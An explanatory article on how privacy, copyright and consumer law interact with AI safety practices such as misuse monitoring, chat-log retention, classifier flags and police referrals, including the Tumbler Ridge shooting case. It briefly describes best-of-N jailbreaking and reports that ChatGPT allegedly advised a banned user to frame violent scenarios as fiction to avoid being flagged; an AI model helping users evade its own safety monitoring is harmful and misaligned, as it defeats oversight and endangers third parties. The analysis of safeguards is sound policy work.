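# When privacy, copyright and consumer law conflict with AI safety practices

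## What the laws require and what safety work needs

AI companies gather and keep information to make their systems safer. They read conversations to find people who are planning harm, record what a system did, let outsiders test it, document the data it learned from, and report accidents. Much of that information describes real people or belongs to somebody else, and older laws govern it. Privacy law limits what a company may do with information about people, copyright law limits copying, and consumer law limits what a business may tell its customers and how far it may change what it has sold them. Legislators wrote most of these rules to address other problems, and safety practices can conflict with any of them. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them, adds safety duties that companies must reconcile with the older rules.

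### Five practices and the information they use

Misuse monitoring means scanning and reviewing conversations to find users who seek to cause harm. Typically, software flags a conversation and an employee reads it, so the practice uses the full text of chats and, once something looks dangerous, details of the account behind them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and colleagues, so reviewers also see information about people who never used the product. Logging means automatically recording inputs, outputs, times and errors so that an investigator can later reconstruct what happened. One set of records often serves both practices, but the legal concern with monitoring is mainly who may read the chats, while with logging it is mainly how long the company may keep them.

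Outside auditors and testers need access to the model, and sometimes to its internal workings, the company's own test results or the training data. The textbook chapter *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists intellectual property rights as an obstacle to such evaluation, along with the systems' technical complexity and the scale at which they run. Training data documentation describes where the data came from and how the company selected and filtered it. Outsiders can use this documentation to look for illegal material, or for gaps in the data that would make a model biased. An authority learns through incident reporting about harm that has already happened, and a useful report may have to include who was hurt and what the user typed.

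The EU now expects some of this from the largest developers. The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, before putting the model on the market, and must report serious incidents by set deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

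The Act's definition of a serious incident, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Privacy and safety can therefore align, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and, on this wording, a grave enough privacy violation by an AI system could be a reportable incident.

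### The GDPR: principles, grounds and erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), covers almost anything a company can do with personal data, including collecting it, storing it, reading it and passing it on. Personal data is information about a person whom someone could identify. The UK keeps its own version of the GDPR. The legal scholar Winau (2023) notes in *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law* that a small amount of personal data in an otherwise anonymous training set is enough for the regulation to apply.

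Article 5 of the GDPR sets out general principles, which the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* summarizes. Three of them often come up in disputes over AI safety.

- Purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way incompatible with them. Further use for scientific research or statistics is permissible.
- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
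- Storage limitation: the company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose needs.

The regulation sets no fixed retention period for chat logs, so the company chooses one and must be able to justify it. This leaves room for safety work, since a pattern of abuse may show up only over months. But the possibility that logs will be useful one day is a weak justification, because the storage limitation principle requires the company to keep them no longer than a stated purpose needs.

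Article 6 also requires every use of personal data to have one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. Consent works poorly for misuse monitoring because a user who is planning harm can refuse it. In practice, companies rely on legal obligation when a statute requires them to act and on legitimate interests when they act voluntarily.

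The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out the test for legitimate interests in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence (the balancing test). Preventing a poisoning or a fraud easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, because the company might be able to scan for a narrower set of signs or strip out names before a person reads the chat. The balance depends on how intrusive the review is, what users could reasonably expect, and what safeguards limit the damage, so two companies with similar monitoring could reach different results under the test. For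 special category data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, the company needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6.

Article 17 gives people a right to have personal data about them erased, for instance when the company no longer needs it. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, compliance with a legal obligation or a public task, public health, archiving and research, and the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims. The research exception applies only where deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, according to *Right to erasure* from the UK regulator, the ICO.

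Voluntary safety monitoring is not on the list. If a company keeps chats on the ground of legitimate interests and a user objects, the company has to show that its reasons override the user's interests or delete the data. But it does not have to delete any records that a statute requires it to keep.

### Copyright and consumer law

To train a model, a company downloads texts, images or code, stores and cleans them, and runs the copies through the training process. Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying even if the finished model never reproduces the work, so each copy needs permission or an exception. The US exception is fair use, which courts decide case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. A company relying on fair use may learn only in court whether it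 was right. The EU has a written exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. It lets a company copy works to which it has lawful access, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, owners must opt out in a machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

Consumer law requires companies to treat customers honestly and fairly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The EU likewise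 bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content, a trader may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract states a valid reason for the change, the consumer pays nothing extra and the trader tells the consumer clearly. If the change hurts the consumer more than slightly, the consumer can usually end the contract. Consumer law in both the US and the EU can therefore apply when a company advertises a model as safe or abruptly restricts one it no longer trusts.

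### Direct conflicts, legal barriers and deterrents

People often describe any friction between these laws and AI safety as a contradiction. Three different situations hide under that word.

A direct conflict exists when one law requires what another forbids. For example, one statute might order a company to keep every chat for two years while another orders it to delete the same chats after thirty days, with no exception in either. A legal barrier is a law that forbids or limits a safety practice that no other law requires. For instance, a company may want to keep flagged chats for ten years to study how attackers change their methods, but storage limitation may prevent this. A deterrent exists when a safety practice is lawful but creates evidence or liability that discourages it. For example, a company that publishes exactly which books it trained on gives the books' authors evidence they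 could use to sue it.

Who can fix the problem depends on which kind it is. A company in a direct conflict breaks the law whatever it does, and only a court, a regulator or a legislature can free it from the conflict. A company facing a legal barrier can comply by giving up the safety practice. Deterrents are the hardest to detect from outside, because a company that decides not to write something down breaks no rule and leaves no record of the decision.

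Many apparently direct conflicts disappear on a closer reading. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, warns that record-keeping under the AI Act can leave personal data in logs and so complicate people's rights to see, correct or erase it. But because the record-keeping is a legal obligation, Article 6 of the GDPR provides a ground for processing the data, and Article 17 makes an exception to the right to erasure. The exception covers only the logging that the law requires, so a company that logs more, or keeps its logs for longer, must justify the excess some other way.

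The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, works the same way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that platforms' duty to protect minors can serve as a legal ground for processing personal data, if the platform can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. For voluntary searches for illegal content, the guidelines point to legitimate interests instead. The EDPB (2026) reported that respondents to the public consultation welcomed this position. The guidelines are about platforms, but their reasoning seems to apply to an AI company's misuse monitoring as well. A regulator could still find a private conversation with a chatbot more sensitive than a public post.

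This mechanism covers only legal obligations under EU law or the national law of an EU country (or, in the UK version, UK law). An American statute or court order does not count on its own, so a company with users in both the US and Europe needs another basis, such as the exception for legal claims. Direct conflicts are most likely across borders, because lawmakers did not write those laws with each other in mind.

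### How lawyers resolve a clash

Exceptions are the most precise tool, because the legislature has already weighed the competing interests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban could have made it a crime to check whether a system generates such material, so it does not apply where national law recognises a defence for lawful activity. The regulation's introductory recitals mention red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to test compliance with the ban. The regulation also widened an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to test for bias.

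Article 2(7) of the AI Act is the most important clause here for deciding which law prevails when two overlap. Under it, EU law on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications applies to personal data processed under the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The clause makes allowance only for the bias-testing exception in Article 4a and for Article 59, on using personal data in supervised test environments called sandboxes. Article 2(9), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, likewise leaves the EU's consumer protection rules intact. To answer a privacy complaint, an AI company therefore needs a specific duty that the GDPR itself recognises as a ground or an exception, not just the safety aims of the AI Act.

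In the remaining cases, a court or regulator applies a proportionality test, which asks whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether something less intrusive would achieve it, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. The legitimate-interests test is one version. These tests can handle situations that no legislator foresaw, but they leave companies uncertain, because a company makes the first judgement itself and may learn years later that it was wrong.

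The new bans show how much can depend on that judgement. Since 2 December 2026 (the date given in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), the AI Act has also prohibited systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably be made to do this, its provider avoids the ban only by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals in the European Union's regulation list abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and suggest that providers who control access to their systems could follow and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". This encourages monitoring but leaves its limits to privacy and data protection law. Because abuse detection is only one of the listed options, a provider would struggle to argue that the law obliges it to read everyone's prompts.

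### Balance or mere coexistence

Winau argued in 2023 that this kind of arrangement is inadequate. The article analyses the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, and its main example is a system that selects job applicants. The proposal required such a system to be accurate and its training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Meeting these requirements may take a lot of personal data, some of it sensitive, while data minimisation limits how much can be used. Winau does not claim that the two laws conflict in general, only in cases where more data helps, and points out that less data sometimes makes a system more accurate.

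In those cases, the word "necessary" partly resolves the tension. Data minimisation limits data to what the purpose needs. If the purpose is to train a hiring system, the AI Act's quality requirements help determine what it needs, and those requirements must in turn be read with minimisation in mind. Strictly speaking, then, the two laws do not directly conflict. But reading each in the light of the other does not settle how many applicants' files are enough, or how much accuracy a company should sacrifice to hold fewer of them. Those decisions require weighing applicants' right to data protection against their right not to suffer discrimination and the employer's interest in a system that works. Winau argues that weighing fundamental rights against each other is a job for the legislature, and that the "mere coexistence" of the two laws does not do it. The proposal's bias-testing exception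 was a rare place where the drafters had done this weighing.

In Winau's account, the institutions make the problem worse. Private standards bodies turn the AI Act's requirements into technical specifications meant to apply generally, while the EDPB and national regulators interpret the GDPR, which often requires case-by-case balancing. The proposal did not require either side to consult the other. Winau wanted substantive rules for striking that balance or, failing that, procedures for coordinating the two sides.

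Arguably, the GDPR leaves the weighing open on purpose, and a fixed ratio of accuracy to privacy would be wrong for most systems. Winau concedes much of this, noting that the law can name the factors but somebody must still apply them to each case. The complaint about missing guidance has held up better. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which was not in the proposal, made the Act's relationship to the GDPR explicit but did not say how to strike the balance. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), companies were still waiting in June 2026 for joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB, and the final version could come by the end of the year. Fazlioglu's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), last updated on 28 October, still found "tension and inconsistency" between the two laws. The Digital Omnibus, a wider package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, was then still going through the legislative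 process.

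## Keeping conversation logs to detect misuse

An AI company can scan a single message for danger without storing it, but it needs stored records to notice that forty harmless-looking messages add up to an attack, or to recognise a banned user who returns under another name. Companies therefore keep conversations, and each extra month of storage is harder to justify under the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

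### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "malware" or "harmless". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of its own model, Claude. Several can run during a conversation, each covering one kind of harm. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write malware, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

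A classifier can run without an archive because it needs only the text it is checking, but improving it requires stored conversations. Engineers have to compare its results with real conversations, and when they learn of a new kind of attack, they may want to search last month's conversations for it.

A flag is a record that a chat looked suspicious, often with a category and a score. Stored flags let a company combine weak signals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Any one variation might look like just an odd question, but stored flags can help a company connect it to the others.

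Human reviewers at OpenAI then look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether the exchange breaks the rules, needs a deeper investigation or poses little risk. A thriller writer and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence, so reviewers need the rest of the conversation, which they can read only if the company has kept it. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. It refers a few users to the police.

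A ban achieves little if the user opens another account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To link accounts, a company needs to keep records after the ban, such as payment details, network addresses or characteristic prompts. Longer retention also protects users who appeal against a ban, because an appeal is hard to judge fairly once the company has deleted the chat.

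### How long the companies keep chats

The rules for consumers appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The rules differ most for flagged chats.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as reasonably necessary; users can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
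| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Up to 3 years if a person has already reviewed the chat |
| Flagged chats | No fixed period | Up to 2 years | No separate period; up to 3 years if a person reviews the chat |
| Classifier scores | No fixed period | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | No separate period |

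Businesses often use the models through an API, which lets them build a model into their own software. For API use, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include classifier outputs, for up to 30 days unless longer retention is needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Anthropic has applied the same two-year and seven-year limits to business customers as to consumers.

Anthropic keeps a chat for the long storage period if an automated system flags it, and the policy mentions no shorter period for chats that a reviewer later clears. Google applies its long period to chats that people review, which may have nothing to do with misuse, because reviewers also check the quality of answers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the user but makes the stored copy more useful for improving a filter than for catching a returning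 offender. Turning off Gemini's history setting cuts the normal storage period to 72 hours, though Google may still have people review those chats for safety.

OpenAI's open-ended rule is the hardest to assess because a user cannot tell from it whether the company will keep a flagged chat for two months or ten years. Anthropic's retention periods are long, but a regulator can ask the company to justify them. The seven-year limit for scores makes some sense under data minimisation, since a score reveals much less than a conversation. However, after two years the text may be gone while the score remains, and a user would struggle to contest a score when nobody can check the conversation it was based on.

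### Zero data retention and the models excluded from it

Some business customers can avoid most of this storage. Under zero data retention, the AI company does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, who become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. Consumer plans do not qualify. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception that applies even to approved customers. If software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review because US law requires the company to report such material.

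In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company designated on 9 June, and their 5.1 and 5.2 successors, which it added on 31 August and 9 November. Prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default, including when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default its staff cannot read the stored chats. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

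Many business customers found this hard to accept. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. The claim about the GDPR is too broad, because a supplier may hold personal data for 30 days if the purpose justifies it and the contract meets the GDPR's requirements.

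Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific obstacles. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Where such a rule is law, it counts as a legal barrier as defined here, because no statute required Anthropic to keep the chats.

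Anthropic changed course within three months. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business. On Amazon's cloud, this concession runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of an Amazon announcement. Live classifiers still screen all the traffic, so Anthropic has given up only the stored history for now.

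OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its frontier models, but reserves the right to withdraw that option for a given model from particular customers after giving them written notice. It can do this to investigate or prevent severe risks, under an arrangement it calls Safety Retention, and its staff may then read the chats that classifiers flag.

### The AI Act's logging duties

These concessions are possible because no general law requires chatbot makers to keep misuse logs. The AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk.

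Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that investigators can trace what went wrong. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's guidance notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

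The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but a tool for ranking job applicants would usually qualify even if it ran on the same model. The duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments postponed the relevant parts of the Act to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

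Data minimisation affects what a hiring tool that scores applicants should log. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The time, the software version, the score and a reference to the application may be enough for that, without a copy of every CV. Some logs must include personal data, however. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists minimum contents, including the input data that led to a match.

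If an applicant asks for erasure in the third month, the employer can refuse to erase the records that the Act requires it to keep, under the exception for legal obligations. By the eighth month, the six-month minimum has passed, and the employer has to show that the tool's purpose requires keeping them longer, perhaps because bias in its scores would emerge only over a full year of hiring.

Article 19 and the GDPR each seem to make an exception for the other. Article 19's six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" EU data protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, and Article 19 imposes one. The most workable reading is that the six-month minimum normally stands, because the GDPR sets no shorter period that could displace it, while the GDPR's principles govern the contents of the log and any storage beyond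 the minimum. If a more specific data protection rule did set a shorter period, that rule would prevail. Either way, the company can obey both laws, so they do not directly conflict.

### The legal ground for voluntary logs

These duties do not cover logs that a chatbot maker keeps voluntarily to detect misuse, so the legal basis for them is usually legitimate interests. Google cites this basis for detecting, preventing and responding to fraud, abuse and security risks in Gemini. The necessity and balancing tests apply separately to each stage of monitoring. Scanning messages as they arrive is fairly easy to defend, but keeping every message for two years in case one matters is much harder, because keeping them for 30 days, or keeping only flagged chats, would serve most of the purpose.

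The legal case for keeping logs is weakest for special category data, because Article 9 of the GDPR contains no exception for legitimate interests. It has an exception for substantial public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law, and a company that monitors voluntarily may have no such law to rely on. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 provides a legal basis for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, subject to conditions.

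The UK has since relaxed the ordinary ground as well. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which took effect in February 2026. The list covers national security, public security and defence, emergencies, the detection, investigation and prevention of crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and some disclosures to bodies that perform public tasks. For a purpose on the list, a company no longer has to weigh its interest against the user's, but it must still show that using the data is necessary.

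An AI company looking for fraudsters in the UK can therefore skip the balancing test, whose outcome is uncertain. The list is less useful for misuse that breaks only the company's own terms, such as an attempt to get explicit fiction past a filter. It also does not justify storing data that is not needed to prevent crime. Users lose some protection under the change, because the necessity test becomes the main limit on what companies keep.

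### How false flags add up

What counts as necessary depends partly on how rare misuse is. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 chats a day, of which 100 are misuse, and its classifier catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate chats, or about 5,000.

If the company keeps every chat for two years, it stores 730 million. If it keeps only the flagged ones, it stores about 5,090 a day, or 3.7 million over the two years, which is about 0.5% of the total. The smaller store clearly fits data minimisation better, but about 98% of the chats in it are innocent. The classifier correctly clears 99.5% of innocent chats, but there are nearly 10,000 of those for every harmful one, so it flags far more innocent chats than harmful ones.

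Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold would still leave about 500 innocent chats a day beside the 90 harmful ones, or 85% of flagged chats. Deleting cleared chats makes a bigger difference. If reviewers checked every flag and the company deleted the innocent chats after 30 days, the store would level off at about 65,700 confirmed cases and 150,000 innocent chats. But this would mean more strangers reading private chats. At three minutes per chat, the checking would take about 32 people working eight hours a day, and they would spend nearly all of that time on innocent people's conversations.

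Keeping only flagged chats also weakens safety, because the company deletes the harmful chats its classifier misses. The classifier misses ten a day, or 7,300 over two years, and a better one built later could not find them.

False flags affect some users more than others. When Anthropic ran a classifier for nuclear-weapons content on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Logs of flagged conversations probably include journalists, nurses and security researchers more often than people who ask for recipes.

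### Finding patterns without reading the chats

Anthropic resolved those nuclear flags with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Taken together, the flagged chats were clearly about the news. Anthropic has used the same method to monitor the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer. It uses the summaries to identify users whose overall activity looks harmful, and reviews those users before taking action.

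Clio, another Anthropic system, does more to hide individual users from analysts. Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). A model first summarises each conversation and is told to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see a map of topics, such as "help with job applications", and can explore it without opening a chat.

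Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the network looked like a violation.

The 94% figure measures how well Clio recovers the mix of topics in artificial data, not what share of real attackers it would find. The minimum group size also hides a lone user with an unusual and dangerous project, whom a safety team may most want to see. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff, so the strongest privacy protection applies to the research use. Clio reduces what staff read, but it still needs a store of conversations to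 work on, and storage limitation still applies to those conversations.

The newer business systems are also meant to solve the storage problem. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps chats either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal against a decision. OpenAI's developer guide now lists the system as an option. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyse a rolling window of traffic in much the same way, but the flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

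Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-flag rate. The arithmetic above suggests these rates matter because, if most flags are false, someone has to read the flagged chats to clear them, and in these systems only the customer can. This works when someone has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants the thief caught, but it works much less well when the customer itself is misusing the model. An attacker who spreads requests across several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot when each company holds its own logs.

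### The dispute over long retention

Opponents of long retention point out that deleted chats can't be stolen. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A store of flagged chats is smaller than a full archive, but a leak from it could do more harm per person because the classifier has already picked out and labeled the conversations about violence, sex and self-harm.

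Stored data also gets used for new purposes. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train models for its safety team on flagged chats, even if the user had not opted in to training. That use is at least close to the original purpose. Users were much less prepared for a court to get involved. When a copyright case forced OpenAI to keep conversations that people had deleted, VentureBeat reported angry reactions, including one post with more than a million views.

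The third worry is that people may stop asking questions if their conversations are logged. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns government surveillance and an encyclopaedia rather than chatbot logs. But chatbot users type out their questions in full, often with their reasons for asking, so they arguably have more to fear from a permanent record than Wikipedia readers do.

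Anthropic replies that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that analyses each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. The company adds that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without comparing current traffic with normal behaviour. In such cases the logs protect the customer whose data they contain. Encryption, access records and automatic deletion reduce the risk of breaches and reuse, but they do less to prevent chilled speech. Storing logs for less time may not prevent much of it either, if the scanning itself deters people.

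This reply is convincing for keeping chats for weeks, but much less so for the longest periods. Anthropic has explained in some detail why it wants to keep business customers' chats for 30 days, but in its consumer policy it gives no comparable reason for keeping flagged chats for two years or scores for seven. Google likewise does not explain in its notice why it keeps reviewed chats for three years. To show necessity under the GDPR, a company would want evidence of how often chats more than a few months old had helped to identify an attacker or decide an appeal. None of the three companies' retention policies includes such a figure.

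## Reporting a dangerous user to the police: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI employees reviewed violent chats by a user in British Columbia, and the company closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The victims were her mother, her younger brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

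### From the ban to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules. They also had to decide whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "credible and imminent planning", and the company did not see any in the chats.

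Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University brief, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times that month and that employees had debated a referral before the leadership decided against one. Several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*.

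The American magazine Mother Jones later published what it said were details of the chats. According to the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine claimed that OpenAI banned the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. If so, the chats named a target, though not the one she attacked.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised her on the second account to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again.

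O'Leary's letter also describes changes to the referral criteria. Reviewers now allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. But it does not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. OpenAI can review them only while it still has the chats, and the need for such reviews is a better reason for keeping flagged conversations beyond a few weeks than any in the companies' retention policies.

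After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. It also agreed to bring Canadian mental health and legal experts into the office that decides on referrals, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

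### What privacy law allowed

O'Leary cited users' privacy as a reason for caution but did not claim that any law had prohibited a report. Three laws could have prohibited one, though all three make exceptions for danger or crime. Canada's federal privacy act for businesses, known as PIPEDA, and British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act generally require consent before a company discloses personal information. Canadian regulators applied both acts when they found in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy law in training early versions of ChatGPT. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing the contents.

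| Provision | A company may disclose without consent if | Must it tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d) | It has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a breach of the law that has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and it tells a government institution | No |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | The recipient needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or safety | Yes, in writing and without delay |
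| British Columbia's act, section 18(1)(j) | The disclosure helps a Canadian police force investigate an offence or decide whether to investigate | No |
| British Columbia's act, section 18(1)(k) | It has reasonable grounds to believe that compelling circumstances affect someone's health or safety | Yes, by post to the last known address |
| Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8) | It believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | No |

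The two Canadian emergency exceptions require the company to tell the person that it has disclosed their information, so they suit a missing hiker better than a would-be attacker. The crime exceptions are more practical for a suspected attacker, and they don't require an emergency either. But PIPEDA's wording requires an offence that is at least "about to be committed", and in June 2025 nobody could have known that an attack was eight months away. OpenAI could have argued that the messages were evidence of an offence, or that its privacy policy had told users it might contact the authorities.

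Privacy law probably allowed OpenAI to report the account. The best evidence is that OpenAI has since loosened its reporting criteria without any change in the law, and would have reported this account under the new ones. PIPEDA would still not allow a company to send the police every dark short story, because the company would have no reasonable grounds to believe that a crime was coming.

The American exception also permits disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Stored Communications Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. That excludes Canada's national police force, the RCMP. If the Act covers chatbots, a company in San Francisco that is worried about a teenager in British Columbia might have to tell the FBI and rely on it to pass the warning on. Whether the Act covers chatbots later became an issue in the litigation.

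### Permission to report and a duty to report

Each provision in the table permits a company to disclose information in certain circumstances, but none requires it to. In June 2025, Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report a threat of violence, and it still does not.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and set crisis intervention requirements for chatbot companies (DLA Piper, 2026). Their protocols would have to cover self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. But the bill as introduced did not require them to report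 violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for that requirement, as Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, pointed out in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

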